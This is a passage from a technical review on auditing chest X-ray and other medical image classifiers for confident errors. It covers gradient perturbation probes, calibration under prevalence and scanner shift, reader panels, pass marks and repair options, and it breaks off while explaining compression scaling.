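The other approach uses image texture. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, summarise how much of each film's signal lies in coarse and fine patterns. They group films with similar profiles and find that classifier failures are strongly concentrated in certain groups. Such a group could reveal a scanner or image-processing problem that is missing from patient records. It could also contain mostly difficult cases, such as films of very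 ill patients taken in bed, so a high error rate alone does not identify the cause.

A gradient is specific to the classifier. The spectral profile describes only the film, and the rotation score depends on RAD-DINO, so those two measures would rank films the same way for any classifier. A gradient can therefore distinguish a film on which one classifier is fragile from a film that is unusual in general. It also finds a damaging direction directly, which random noise rarely does.

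A film is not more likely to be misdiagnosed just because its classification is more sensitive to small changes in the image. If nearly every film's classification flips within one grey level, the search succeeds on nearly all of them and gives little help in choosing which to review. To justify their use, gradient-based rankings need to identify films for review better than methods that require much less computation.

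### Counting the confident errors that a review finds

Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, provide a useful way to measure this. They count false-confidence events, with τ as the confidence threshold. Capture at a review budget α is the share of all such events that a reviewer finds by checking the top fraction α of the ranking:

Capture@α = (events among the reviewed cases) / (all events)

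Suppose the pneumothorax classifier makes 20 false-confidence errors on 1,000 films. If a reviewer checks 200 films and finds 12 of the errors, capture at 20% is 12/20, or 0.60. Choosing the films at random would give 0.20 on average.

Cenacchi and colleagues tested rankings on seven tabular datasets, such as bank records and measurements from physics experiments. Their rankings combine confidence, similarity to the training data and stability under small changes. With τ at 0.90 and a 20% budget, their best ranking captured 67 to 74% of false-confidence events on three datasets, compared with 11 to 31% for the best existing method. On two of the other four datasets, the existing method did better, and on another, their ranking was barely distinguishable from random review.

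In the ablation, most of the ranker's performance came from confidence. On the three best datasets, a ranker that used only measures of certainty captured an average of 79.7% of the dangerous errors, compared with 72.3% for the full version and 28.6% for a ranker that used only stability. With two classes, all the certainty measures can be calculated from confidence alone, so confidence was enough to find most of the dangerous errors once the ranker had learned how to use it from labelled validation data.

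Sorting by confidence captured less than 3% of false-confidence events on the same datasets, far fewer than random review. Reviewing the most confident predictions first finds few errors, because they are the least likely to be wrong. Starting with the least confident can also fail, because predictions below 0.90 confidence don't count as false-confidence events.

A fair baseline reviews films in order of increasing confidence, starting at 0.90, so that the whole budget goes to films that could count as overconfident errors. A naive baseline starts with the least confident predictions. If 300 of 1,000 films have a confidence below 0.90, it would use up a budget of 200 films without finding any overconfident errors. The learned certainty ranker probably follows a rule similar to the fair baseline's. Beating only the naive baseline does not show that a gradient probe adds information beyond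 confidence.

### Plain confidence in medical benchmarks

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets covering colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The scores included averages over several networks, distances to training images and a second network trained to predict errors. None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat softmax confidence, and repeating many of the comparisons with two other network designs gave the same result.

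Softmax confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUC above 0.75 on every dataset. But even with a threshold that falsely flagged 20% of the correct predictions, it missed a large share of the errors on most datasets, so a better score would be valuable. None of the nine scores was a gradient probe, so the benchmark is a reason for caution about probes but does not show that one would fail.

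Later comparisons reached similar conclusions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared a broad range of methods and causes of failure, and found that a simple softmax score performed best overall. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) tested methods on four biomedical tasks, using degraded images, images from new sources and unfamiliar forms of disease, and found that none reliably prevented confident errors.

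One method in that study, Monte Carlo dropout, did improve slightly on plain softmax. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. This lowered the average error rate among accepted predictions in eight of 13 comparisons, tied in four and did worse in one. On chest X-rays without distribution shift, the rate fell from 15.3% to 14.9%. Kalita and Singh found a similar benefit when they averaged confidence over shifted and mirrored photographs, which raised the AUC from 0.920 to 0.939 on one group of networks. Averaging over small changes seems more promising than using the amount of disagreement as a warning, though the gains are modest.

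More recently, Chapagai and colleagues measured how much each prediction on a chest X-ray changed when they mirrored the film, and compared this with the prediction's margin from the decision threshold as an indicator of error. For positive predictions, the margin was the best single indicator in five of six combinations of network and hospital, and mirroring did about as well in the sixth. Keeping only the half of the positive predictions with the largest margins lowered the share of false positives by 6 to 14 percentage points. Mirroring is a much cruder test than a gradient search, but the margin is the baseline that a gradient search has to beat on real films.

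### The same number of films for every method

A direct comparison would give a gradient probe, random perturbation and plain confidence the same number of films to review. For the pneumothorax classifier, a team could collect consecutive unlabelled films from the hospital that will use it and keep those with a confidence of at least 0.90. It would then rank the same films in four ways:

| Ranking | Films reviewed first |
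|---|---|
| Plain confidence | Lowest confidence, starting at 0.90 |
| Random perturbation | Largest movement of the logit under random changes, after allowing for confidence |
| Gradient probe | Smallest change that flips the label, after allowing for confidence |
| Random order | Films drawn by chance |

Random and gradient changes should use the same measure of size and follow the same rules on grey levels and colour channels. The team would fix all four rankings before anyone reads the films. It would rank positive and negative predictions separately because a missed pneumothorax is usually more harmful than a false alarm, and because the many negative predictions could crowd out the positives in a combined ranking, or the reverse.

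Radiologists would then read every film near the top of any list, without seeing the classifier's output or knowing which list the film came from. A CT scan taken at about the same time would provide a better reference where one exists. The main result would be the number of false-confidence events on each list. Calculating capture normally requires the total number of events, which would mean labelling every film. Here the counts are enough to compare the four lists, because they all come from the same films and share the same total.

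The review has to cover many films. Suppose 5% of the films on the confidence list and 8% of those on the gradient list are false-confidence events. With 300 films per list, that is 15 errors against 24. If the lists do not overlap, the difference of nine has a standard error of about six, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,200 films per list, the difference would be 36 with a standard error of about 12, which would be convincing. These figures assume that errors stay equally common further down the lists, but Bennette and colleagues found that the yield fell.

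A gradient probe could do worse in this comparison and still be useful. If it reveals that the classifier responds to chest drains, for example, the team can compare the classifier's errors on real films with and without drains. The cats-and-dogs study shows how a few errors can point to a wider fault. This use needs its own test, in which the team writes down the suspected cue before checking it on new films.

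### From finding errors to preventing them

Even a good ranking prevents an error only if someone corrects the diagnosis in time, and readers may follow the classifier instead. Bernhardt and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong predictions misled even experts, and Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not undo the harm from a biased model. In Cohen and colleagues' reader study, counterfactual videos did not significantly lower readers' trust in false positives.

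Retraining or recalibrating the classifier is another way to act on the results. Cenacchi and colleagues gave more weight to suspicious examples when they recalibrated their tabular models, but correcting the scores was much harder than finding the errors. On the three best datasets, average ECE fell only from 0.007 to 0.006. Sorting by recalibrated confidence captured 1.8% of false-confidence events, up from 1.2% but still far below the 20% expected from random review.

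A trial of the third claim would randomly assign films to different review rules, such as extra readings chosen by the gradient probe or the same number chosen by confidence. It would compare missed pneumothoraces, unnecessary treatment and delays to other patients' reports. Delays matter because every extra reading takes a radiologist's time away from another film.

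## How hospital data differ from what the probes assume

A gradient probe alters existing images, usually by a few grey levels per pixel. Hospital data can change because a radiology department buys a new machine, starts taking emergency patients or updates the software that prepares images for display. Any of these changes can make a classifier overconfident without producing the kind of pixel pattern that the probe finds.

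| What the probe takes for granted | What changes in practice | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes separately and slightly | A new scanner or protocol changes all the pixels together, often by more | The budget may exclude the real change |
| Patients resemble those in the starting images | Age, severity and other illnesses differ | The search starts from unrepresentative films |
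| The disease is as common as in the calibration data | Prevalence varies between places and over time | The same confidence goes with a different accuracy |
| Labels have a fixed meaning | Hospitals treat "possible pneumothorax" differently | The number of wrong predictions changes although the images don't |
| Preprocessing stays the same | Cropping, windowing and file conversion differ | The classifier receives a different image of the same patient |
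| Devices in the image stay the same | Drains, pacemakers and side markers vary | A small budget cannot add a tube |

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prevalence shift, in which the disease becomes rarer or more common, from covariate shift, in which the images change, for example because of new scanners or new kinds of patient. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a new disease that appears during a pandemic. A change in labelling rules fits neither category, and several shifts often happen at once.

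### A confidence of 0.90 where the disease is rarer

Suppose the pneumothorax classifier is perfectly calibrated at a hospital where 10.4% of films show a pneumothorax. That is the share in the NIH test set that Pedersen and colleagues used. The classifier then moves to a hospital where the share is 0.4%, as in the Spanish collection. Assume that films with a pneumothorax look the same at both hospitals, and so do films without one. Bayes' rule then gives

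new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital) / (odds of disease at the old hospital)

A probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. The odds of disease are 0.104/0.896 = 0.116 at the old hospital and 0.004/0.996 = 0.0040 at the new one. For a film that scores 0.90 at the new hospital, the odds of a pneumothorax are therefore 9 × 0.0040/0.116 = 0.31, so about 24 of every 100 such films show one. A film there would have to score 0.996 to have a 90% chance of showing a pneumothorax.

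Confident negative predictions become less reliable when a classifier moves to a hospital where the disease is more common. If the classifier is calibrated at the hospital with 0.4% prevalence and moves to the one with 10.4%, a "no pneumothorax" prediction with a confidence of 0.99 is right only 77% of the time. Software that sets normal films aside could make many more dangerous errors after such a move.

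Moving to the hospital with the rarer disease requires subtracting 3.36 from every logit. Temperature scaling can't do this. The film that scored 0.90 has a logit of 2.20, and dividing that by any positive number leaves it positive, so the probability stays above 0.5. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) therefore includes a constant term in its recalibration. A later version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), covers 30 medical tasks and finds that a hospital can estimate its own prevalence reliably without labelling new images.

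Subtracting a constant from the logit does not change its gradient, so a search on the logit moves in the same direction but has further to go. In the linear version of the classifier, the fictional film needs a change of about 1.1 grey levels per pixel to rise from 0.70 to 0.90. After the correction, it starts at 0.07 and needs a change of about 4.0 grey levels per pixel to reach 0.90. If the team has saved the highest logit that each search reached, it can recalculate the results for a new prevalence without searching again.

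The correction is safe only if nothing but prevalence has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a new scanner can shift a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence, and that correcting for prevalence in that case may make calibration far worse. To distinguish the two, they estimate the new prevalence, resample the old images to match it, and compare the old and new images using features from a separate network. If the features still differ, the scanner or the patients have changed too. With 250 mammography exams, comparing the classifier's outputs alone detected only 25% of the changes in scanner mix, whereas comparing features from any of the trained networks detected at least 80%.

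### The same software on different machines

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial program, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. After adjustment for age, breast density and medical history, the Philips scores were still about ten points below the others.

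With one threshold for all three machines, the program flagged 23.5% of the Siemens mammograms and 5.0% of the Philips ones. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens images. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machines cut the misses to 8, but that result is probably optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same mammograms they tested it on. According to an executive at the manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain why the program missed a larger share of cancers on Philips images.

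The scale of the scores can shift even when a classifier ranks patients as well as before. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 test of Google's mammography system at two London screening services, with a threshold based on images from 2016. The AUC was still 0.98, but the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of the women for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. In the older images, the recall rate was 6.3% for one Hologic scanner model and 10.9% for a newer one.

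CT adds another source of variation because software reconstructs each image from the scanner's measurements. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a detection program validated with one reconstruction method may become less sensitive, or raise more false alarms, with another. A team using a probe therefore needs to record the scanner's make, model, software version and reconstruction settings.

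### Two chest X-ray classifiers on another hospital's films

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, examined confidence on films from a new hospital. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on 191,027 films from Stanford's CheXpert collection to detect pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They then tested both networks on 202 other CheXpert films and on films from MIMIC-CXR (1,816 for pneumothorax and 1,702 for effusion). They used the 202 CheXpert films to fit a temperature for each network and disease, and applied it unchanged to MIMIC-CXR.

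| | ResNet, pneumothorax | DenseNet, pneumothorax | ResNet, effusion | DenseNet, effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on CheXpert | 0.914 | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.926 |
| AUC on MIMIC-CXR | 0.836 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.853 |
| Fitted temperature | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| MIMIC-CXR ECE before scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.100 |
| MIMIC-CXR ECE after scaling | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.181 | 0.105 |
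| MIMIC-CXR confidence when wrong, before scaling | 0.833 | 0.791 | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| MIMIC-CXR confidence when wrong, after scaling | 0.864 | 0.819 | 0.764 | 0.741 |

AUC fell by 7.3 to 12.5 percentage points. The DenseNet classified pneumothorax better than the ResNet on CheXpert but worse on MIMIC-CXR. This reversal is uncertain because, at a prevalence of 3.5%, only about seven of the 202 CheXpert films show a pneumothorax. The 95% confidence intervals for the CheXpert AUCs overlap, running from 0.809 to 0.989 for the ResNet and from 0.872 to 0.989 for the DenseNet, and the MIMIC-CXR intervals also overlap. The researchers had also used the CheXpert films to choose the best version of each network, which probably inflates both CheXpert AUCs.

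Temperature scaling barely changed the ECE but raised confidence on wrong predictions in all four settings. That rise was inevitable because the fitted temperatures were below 1, which pushes every probability away from 0.5 without correcting any errors. The more useful finding is that the temperatures did not help at the new hospital, where the Brier score got slightly worse in three settings and stayed the same in the fourth. The pneumothorax temperatures were rough estimates even for Stanford, because they were fitted on about seven pneumothoraces.

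Temperature scaling raises a raw pneumothorax confidence of 0.85 from the ResNet to about 0.90, so a probe that counts raw confidences would miss some of the false-confidence events that the hospital sees.

The ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) for pneumothorax was lower on MIMIC-CXR than on CheXpert (0.022 versus 0.080), even though its AUC fell. Zhang, Lam and colleagues attribute this to the higher prevalence of pneumothorax in MIMIC-CXR, which offset the network's underconfidence. Sample size may also have contributed, since chance inflates the ECE when 202 films are spread over 15 bins. For effusion, the ResNet's ECE rose from 0.100 to 0.181, so averaging the two diseases would have hidden most of the change.

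Labelling rules can also affect a result. The study's researchers counted uncertain findings as positive in training but excluded them when testing on MIMIC-CXR, which removed 133 of 1,835 films from the effusion test. Counting all 133 as positive instead of negative would raise the share of films with effusion by seven percentage points. A team that moves a probe to a new hospital has to decide how to treat such films before it can say which predictions are wrong.

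Grad-CAM heatmaps suggest why the DenseNet did worse. The map highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 confident and correct pneumothorax predictions, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. The researchers suspect that many of Stanford's pneumothoraces came from procedures such as inserting a catheter on the right side. The ResNet's maps varied more, and it made four confident false alarms. These numbers are small, and a heatmap cannot establish the cause, but comparing pneumothoraces on the left and right would be an easy way to test the idea.

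### X-ray machines and drains as shortcuts

The classifier in the MedCLIP study may have used the X-ray machine as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. Philips and Imaging Dynamics machines each took about half of the Spanish test films, but 78 of the 82 films with a pneumothorax came from Philips machines, so a classifier could do well by recognising the machine. Pedersen and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.875 on all the films, but 0.801 on the Philips films and 0.852 on the others.

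The overall figure can exceed both of the others only if comparisons between films from different machines raise it. Given the number of films in each group, the classifier must have scored Philips films with a pneumothorax above Imaging Dynamics films without one at least 94% of the time, but it scored them above Philips films without one only 80% of the time. The classifier may respond to the look of Philips images, or the patients X-rayed on Philips machines may have been sicker, so that even their films without a pneumothorax looked more suspicious. In either case, a hospital with only Philips machines should expect a figure closer to 0.80.

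Pedersen and colleagues also tracked confidence through the network's 16 blocks. On the Spanish films, confidence jumped at the third block, and on the NIH films the groups separated at the thirteenth. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had linked early jumps to diffuse patterns, such as noise from a machine, and late jumps to local objects, such as a drain. But the Imaging Dynamics films also carry a letter "R", which is a local object, so the researchers could not tell which cue was responsible.

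The study measures confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Among NIH films without a pneumothorax, predictions were further from 0.5 for films with a drain, but the distance does not show whether they were above or below it. The average distance was below 0.25 both with and without a drain, so the average predicted probability of pneumothorax on these films was at least 0.25, in a test set where 10.4% of films show one. Much of the reported overconfidence may come from overestimating pneumothorax in general, and less of it from drains.

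### Rotated and repeated skin photographs

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists do. They rotated and flipped the images and changed their brightness and contrast. These changes moved the predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions across the decision threshold, depending on the test set, even though training had included the same kinds of change. The median change in predicted probability was only 0.014, so many of these lesions were probably already close to the threshold.

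The classifier's predictions were inconsistent more often across repeat photographs than under the artificial changes. In images from a US veterans' hospital, they were inconsistent for 24 of 79 lesions (30%) that staff had photographed more than once during the same visit, compared with 16 of 101 lesions (16%) under the artificial changes. Repeat photographs vary in angle and magnification as well as lighting, and they require no simulation, so a clinic could easily collect some for its own test.

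Temperature scaling on the development images also did not keep the classifier calibrated on the veterans' images, where its confidence implied 90.7% accuracy but its actual accuracy was 77.2%. It was also about as confident on actinic keratosis and seborrheic keratosis, two skin conditions absent from its training data, as it was on melanomas. A search that starts only from melanomas and moles could not have found that problem.

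The stress tests counted predictions that crossed a melanoma probability threshold of about 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the test set. A check for overconfidence should also record the highest confidence of any wrong prediction across all versions of an image.

### Average and worst-case robustness

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that the average effect of realistic changes matters more in medicine than the worst possible change. They define the probabilistic robustness of an image x as

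R(x, γ) = P(the classifier gives x + δ the correct label), for random changes δ no larger than γ

A gradient search looks for any harmful change within the budget, while robustness, R, measures how common harmful changes are. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao estimated R for bowel tissue slides from the MedMNIST collection. A ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the original images correctly, but its R was 66.0% when the images were out of focus and 40.2% under motion blur. A ResNet-50's R under motion blur was only slightly higher, at 40.7%. The study covered one dataset and did not include a worst-case search, so it does not show which measure better predicts errors in a clinic.

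Average robustness is most useful when the changes are random, as with sensor noise, and less useful when a fault always affects the same patients. Suppose an old portable X-ray machine takes 2% of a hospital's films, and the classifier gets all of those wrong and the rest right. Its average robustness is 0.98, but every patient imaged on that machine gets a wrong prediction. A team could report the average for each machine and patient group, along with the worst result within the hospital's range of settings.

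An average also depends on how often each change occurs. A department that rarely produces blurred images should give blur little weight, and it can measure how often blur occurs in its own films.

### Whether resistance to small changes carries over

Mouton and colleagues tested part of the idea that a classifier that resists small pixel changes might also cope with a new scanner. They trained some networks to resist changes of up to 4/255. This training discourages reliance on the fragile, invisible patterns described earlier. They then compared these networks with ordinary ones on original images and on images degraded by blur, noise, altered contrast, compression and similar changes.

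| Balanced accuracy | Tissue slides | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, original images | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| Resistant network, original images | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary network, degraded images | 24.9% | 27.7% |
| Resistant network, degraded images | 45.8% | 60.9% |

The fragile patterns improved performance on images from the original source but reduced it on degraded ones. Over five tasks, the resistant networks lost 2 to 12 percentage points on the original images and gained 8 to 33 on most of the degraded sets. The exception was pneumonia, the only task that used chest X-rays, so the result gives little support to the idea that a more resistant pneumothorax classifier would do better at another hospital.

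The degraded images were also artificial, and none came from a new hospital. The ordinary networks were not trained on such degradations, and that training might have narrowed the gap. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), the preferred network ranked first on average on both clean and corrupted images, but the study concludes that resistance to adversarial changes is a separate problem that needs its own methods. Passing a gradient probe at one hospital is therefore only weak evidence about how a classifier will behave at another.

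### Adapting the probe to a hospital

The starting images should come from the hospital that will use the classifier and pass through its own preprocessing software. For the pneumothorax check, the team could divide the 400 films by machine and ward as well as by chest drain and sex. It should not select only films with no other findings. Zhang, Lam and colleagues found that calibration was mostly worse on such films, probably because most positive films in the training data showed several diseases.

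The team can then search over the settings that vary in practice instead of over individual pixels. Let A(x; θ) be a simulation that turns film x into the film that settings θ would produce, where θ might include brightness, contrast, blur and noise level. The team looks for the θ within the local range that maximizes the logit of the wrong diagnosis. If the simulation is differentiable, the chain rule gives the gradient of that logit with respect to each setting, as it does for the latent code of a generative model.

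The results can differ greatly from those of a pixel search. In the linear classifier, the fictional film contributes 1.847 to the logit and the constant term is −1. Multiplying every pixel by 1.1 raises the logit from 0.847 to 1.03 and the probability from 0.70 to 0.74. Reaching 0.90 this way would require making the film 73% brighter, even if no pixel reached its maximum. A pixel search reaches 0.90 with a change of only about 1.1 grey levels. So the classifier's output for this film is very sensitive to a tailored pattern but fairly insensitive to exposure, which a new X-ray machine is more likely to change.

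The search does not need gradients when there are only a few settings. *CoDA* (2026) combines several stages of the imaging process and searches for the settings that together most reduce correctness, keeping each within a clinically plausible range. It searches combinations because two small changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. It uses both random and Bayesian optimisation, and the Bayesian method uses earlier trials to choose the next ones. A probe would use the logit of the wrong diagnosis as its objective.

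For CT, the dose is a natural setting to vary. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) simulates a lower dose by reducing the number of X-ray photons that enter the patient, which increases the noise while largely preserving its texture. The team should average each result over several random noise patterns. Otherwise the search may succeed only because of one particular pattern, which is the same problem that arises when pixels are changed separately.

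The ranges a probe tests should come from local measurements. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) imitates contrast differences between scanners by multiplying contrast by factors from 0.2 to 2.5. A fivefold loss of contrast is probably far larger than any difference between two working X-ray machines, so a failure at that setting is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on another machine. Images of a standard test object, taken on every machine in the department, would give a more realistic range.

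Radiologists still have to read the altered films, because lower contrast can hide the edge of a small pneumothorax. If the classifier stays 95% confident that there is no pneumothorax on a film too poor to show one, that confidence is unjustified even though it has not risen.

How much of the check to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Only the prevalence | Recalculate confidence from the saved logits |
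| Labelling rule | Relabel the starting films, then search again on those whose label changed |
| Patients or wards | Choose new starting films and search again |
| Replacement machine of the same model | Compare outputs on paired images, and search again if they differ by more than a limit set in advance |
| New scanner model, protocol or reconstruction software | Measure new ranges, choose new films and repeat the whole check |

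*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends full re-validation for a new slide scanner model and a more limited comparison for a like-for-like replacement. A pathology laboratory can compare two scanners by scanning the same slides on both. Taking a second X-ray just for a test would expose the patient to more radiation, but after a software update a hospital can process the same stored exposures with the old and new versions. Hospitals need routine monitoring to detect unannounced changes.

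## Setting pass marks, reporting results and acting on a failure

Suppose the team has run the pneumothorax specification with a budget of 2/255. On 60 of the 400 starting films, the search raised the classifier's confidence in the wrong label to 0.90 or more. Three radiologists compared each altered film with its original without knowing which was which. In 48 of the 60 pairs, at least two of the radiologists saw no added evidence for the wrong label. The team now has to decide whether the classifier is fit for use and, if not, what to change.

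### What 48 failures in 400 films mean

The failure rate is 48/400, or 12%. Wilson's method, which works well for small proportions, gives the 95% interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of films and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 9% to 16%. The total says less than the breakdown by group, which might look like this:

| Group (100 films each) | Failures | 95% interval |
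|---|---|---|
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 30 | 22–40% |
| No drain, no pneumothorax | 10 | 6–17% |
| No drain, pneumothorax | 6 | 3–12% |
| Drain, pneumothorax | 2 | 1–7% |

The 30 false alarms on films with a drain suggest that the classifier uses the drain as a shortcut. The six failures on undrained pneumothoraces are more dangerous, because the classifier became confident that the lung had not collapsed.

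The 12% also depends on the team's choice of four equal groups. At a hospital where 0.4% of films show a pneumothorax and 5% of the others show a drain, the rate weighted by how common each group is would be about 11%. Films with a pneumothorax would contribute almost nothing to it, so one overall rate could hide the worst failures.

The search created all 48 failing images, and the classifier may have classified all 400 originals correctly, so neither 11% nor 12% is a misdiagnosis rate.

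Suppose a second classifier goes through the same audit with 300 films and no failures. If its true failure rate were r, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − r)^300, which drops to 5% when r is about 1%. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1% with one-sided 95% confidence, or 1.2% with a two-sided 95% interval. This limit applies only to the search, budget and method of choosing films used in the audit. A hospital that takes 100,000 films a year can't conclude that the classifier will misread at most 1,000 of them. A better search might succeed on many of the same 300 films, and some real errors are stable under small changes, as the retinal scans with drusen showed.

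### What a pass mark should rest on

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that developers fix success criteria in advance and justify them clinically, for instance from the literature. Clinical justification is hard for a gradient probe because there is no good evidence linking a search's success rate to missed diagnoses. Choosing a pass mark of 5% rather than 2% is therefore partly a judgement, and the team should say so.

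Pass marks should be based first on what happens after a confident error. If the software sets films aside unread, the pass mark for a false "no pneumothorax" should be much stricter than for a false alarm. Pass marks should apply only to perturbation budgets within the range measured on the hospital's own machines, though tests with larger budgets are still worth running.

A pass mark based on comparison with the classifier already in use is easier to defend than an absolute figure. The FDA recommends testing a diagnostic device and its comparator on the same patients. Suppose the new classifier fails on 48 of the 400 films and the current one fails on 30, including 20 on which both fail. Then only the new classifier fails on 28 films, and only the current one fails on 10. The difference of 18 has a standard error of about six, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

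The pass mark should also apply to the upper end of the interval rather than to the observed rate. If the team requires the upper limit to be below 5%, an audit of 400 films allows 11 failures, and a classifier with a true failure rate of 3% would fail the audit slightly more than half the time. A group of 100 films allows no failures, so a classifier with a true rate of 1% would fail 63% of the time. A group of 300 allows seven, and the same classifier would almost always pass. The specification's groups of 100 are large enough to reveal a problem with drains, but too small for a strict pass mark in each group.

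### Why a low ECE is not enough

A pass mark based only on ECE could reward the fault the probe is meant to find. In four of the six combinations of network and non-medical dataset that Obadinma and colleagues tested, ECE fell after a search that raised confidence.

A more striking example is their test of an ensemble that averaged the outputs of a ResNet and a vision transformer. A gradient search aimed at lowering confidence reduced the ensemble's mean confidence from 0.920 to 0.637, but the ensemble stayed fairly well calibrated, with its ECE rising only from 0.028 to 0.048. The overall gap between accuracy and confidence can't exceed the ECE, so accuracy must have fallen from at least 0.89 to at most 0.69.

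A suitable ECE pass mark also depends on the number of diagnoses. Obadinma and colleagues prove that a search that keeps the labels fixed can raise the ECE to at most 1 − q/K, where q is accuracy and K is the number of classes. At 90% accuracy, the ceiling is 0.55 with two diagnoses and 0.94 with 14, so one pass mark would not suit both classifiers. In this audit, half the starting films show a pneumothorax, so the ECE measured on them is not the classifier's ECE across the hospital's patients.

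### How many readers

The FDA's recommendations on validation don't specify a number of readers. Three is a sensible minimum because it allows a majority without a tie. If each reader overlooked added evidence in 20% of pairs, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would overlook it in 10.4% of pairs with three readers and 5.8% with five. In practice, extra readers would help less because a faint line is hard for everyone to see.

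The control pairs give a better idea of how far to trust the panel. Suppose the team mixed in 20 pairs in which one film had a real, small pneumothorax, and the panel spotted 16 of them. If the panel also detects 80% of the added evidence in the candidates, the 12 in which it saw such evidence suggest that 15 really had it. That would leave 45 unsupported failures instead of 48, or 11%. If the panel's true detection rate were only 58%, the lower end of the 95% interval for 16 out of 20, about 39 would remain, or 10%. The audit's result would therefore stand even if the panel were fairly poor, provided the control pairs are about as hard as the altered ones. When a correction like this would change a fail into a pass, the team needs more readers.

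### What to report

Another team should be able to repeat the check and arrive at the same count. The items below go with the written specification.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact classifier version, preprocessing and confidence scale | A later version may behave differently |
| Search code, objective, steps, restarts and random seeds | "PGD at 2/255" describes many different searches |
| Results of a gradient-free search and of random changes | The first may reveal masked gradients; the second shows what undirected noise does |
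| Starting films, their source and starting confidences | Borderline films are easier to push over 0.90 |
| Candidates, confirmed failures and intervals by group and budget | The drop from 60 to 48 depends on the readers |
| Each reader's votes and the results on control pairs | Others can apply a different majority rule |
| Excluded films and departures from the plan | Both can hide failures |
| False-confidence events on the unaltered films | These are real errors |

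The FDA warns that a device's quality filter may discard difficult cases as poor images, and suggests a check that assumes the device would have got every discarded image wrong. If the pneumothorax software had rejected 15 of the 400 films before the search, the worst-case rate would be 63/400, or 16%.

The precision of the results depends more on the number of patients than on the number of searches. Testing four budgets on 400 films makes 1,600 searches but only 400 patients, and a confidence interval that treats the searches as independent could be half as wide as it should be. If privacy rules prevent the team from sharing the films, it can still publish the code, the settings and a table of results without patient details.

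### Repairs and the evidence for them

The most sensible first response to the drain failures is to add training films with a drain and no pneumothorax, and more with an undrained pneumothorax, so that a drain no longer predicts the diagnosis. This deals with the probable cause instead of adjusting the score afterwards. The evidence for it is thin, though, because Yu and colleagues gained about one percentage point of accuracy by adding generated images, and that was on photographs.

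Recalibration can improve audit results without repairing the classifier. With a temperature of 1.48, the search would have to raise the logit to 3.25 instead of 2.20 to reach 0.90 confidence. Some of the 60 candidates would fall below that threshold, but so would many correct predictions. The specification avoids this by using confidence before temperature scaling. Since retraining can also lower confidence across the board, the team should report how many correct predictions still reach 0.90 after any repair.

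Obadinma and colleagues published a broad comparison of defences against their maximum miscalibration search. The table shows the ResNet-50's ECE after the search.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Splines (recalibration with a flexible curve) | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| AAA (altered scores meant to mislead query searches) | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
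| Adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Adversarial training on confidence | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Compression scaling did best overall, but it would be a bad choice for the pneumothorax classifier. The method sorts predictions into bins by confidence and moves each bin into a higher, narrower range:

new confidence = lower edge of new bin + (old confidence − lower edge of old bin) × (width of new bin / width of old bin)

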